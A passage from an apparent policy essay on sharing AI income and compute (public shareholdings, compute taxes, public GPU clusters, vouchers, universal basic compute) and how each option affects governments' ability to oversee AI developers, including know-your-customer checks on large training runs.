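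Of these proposals, public shareholdings lose the least if chips become plentiful, because they pay out the ordinary return on capital as well as the extra profit from scarcity. But a dividend doesn't give people the power to stop what an AI company does, which requires votes, courts or another supplier.

### Opportunity and oversight

Income from AI can be shared without making AI harder to supervise, because receiving a dividend doesn't give anyone a new ability to train models. The danger of government stakes in AI developers is a conflict of interest, since the government loses money when its regulator delays a release. A compute tax would even make inspection easier, because collecting it requires a register of how many chips each owner has.

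Sharing time on a public cluster adds little risk either. The operator knows who applied, what they proposed and how much they used. The average IndiaAI project received about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough for roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP on H100s, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If officials gave all 9.3 million GPU-hours to one developer, the total would exceed that threshold, though they would have only one project to inspect.

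Overseeing shared compute becomes harder when recipients can publish the models they train with it. The Takshashila Institution would replace India's application process for compute with vouchers that people could spend at any approved cloud company, provided they publish their models. Vouchers would save start-ups months of waiting, and published models would help others who can't afford training. But nobody can take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous. The government could issue the vouchers but require the largest projects to test their models for safety before publishing them.

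Resale creates a similar problem for universal basic compute. Completing a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, so a developer would need the slices of about 48 million people. If brokers bought the slices under many names, no single purchase would look suspicious. But the chips would still have to work together in a few clusters, so the clusters' operators could catch this if the law made them identify who was behind each large job.

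Indian suppliers that accept the government's invitation to sell computing time worldwide will have to do that kind of checking anyway, because they will need to know which customers are Chinese to comply with the American rule of November 2026. A duty to serve could also allow such checks. A cloud company would have to accept a start-up that competes with it, but could still refuse a customer who won't identify themselves.
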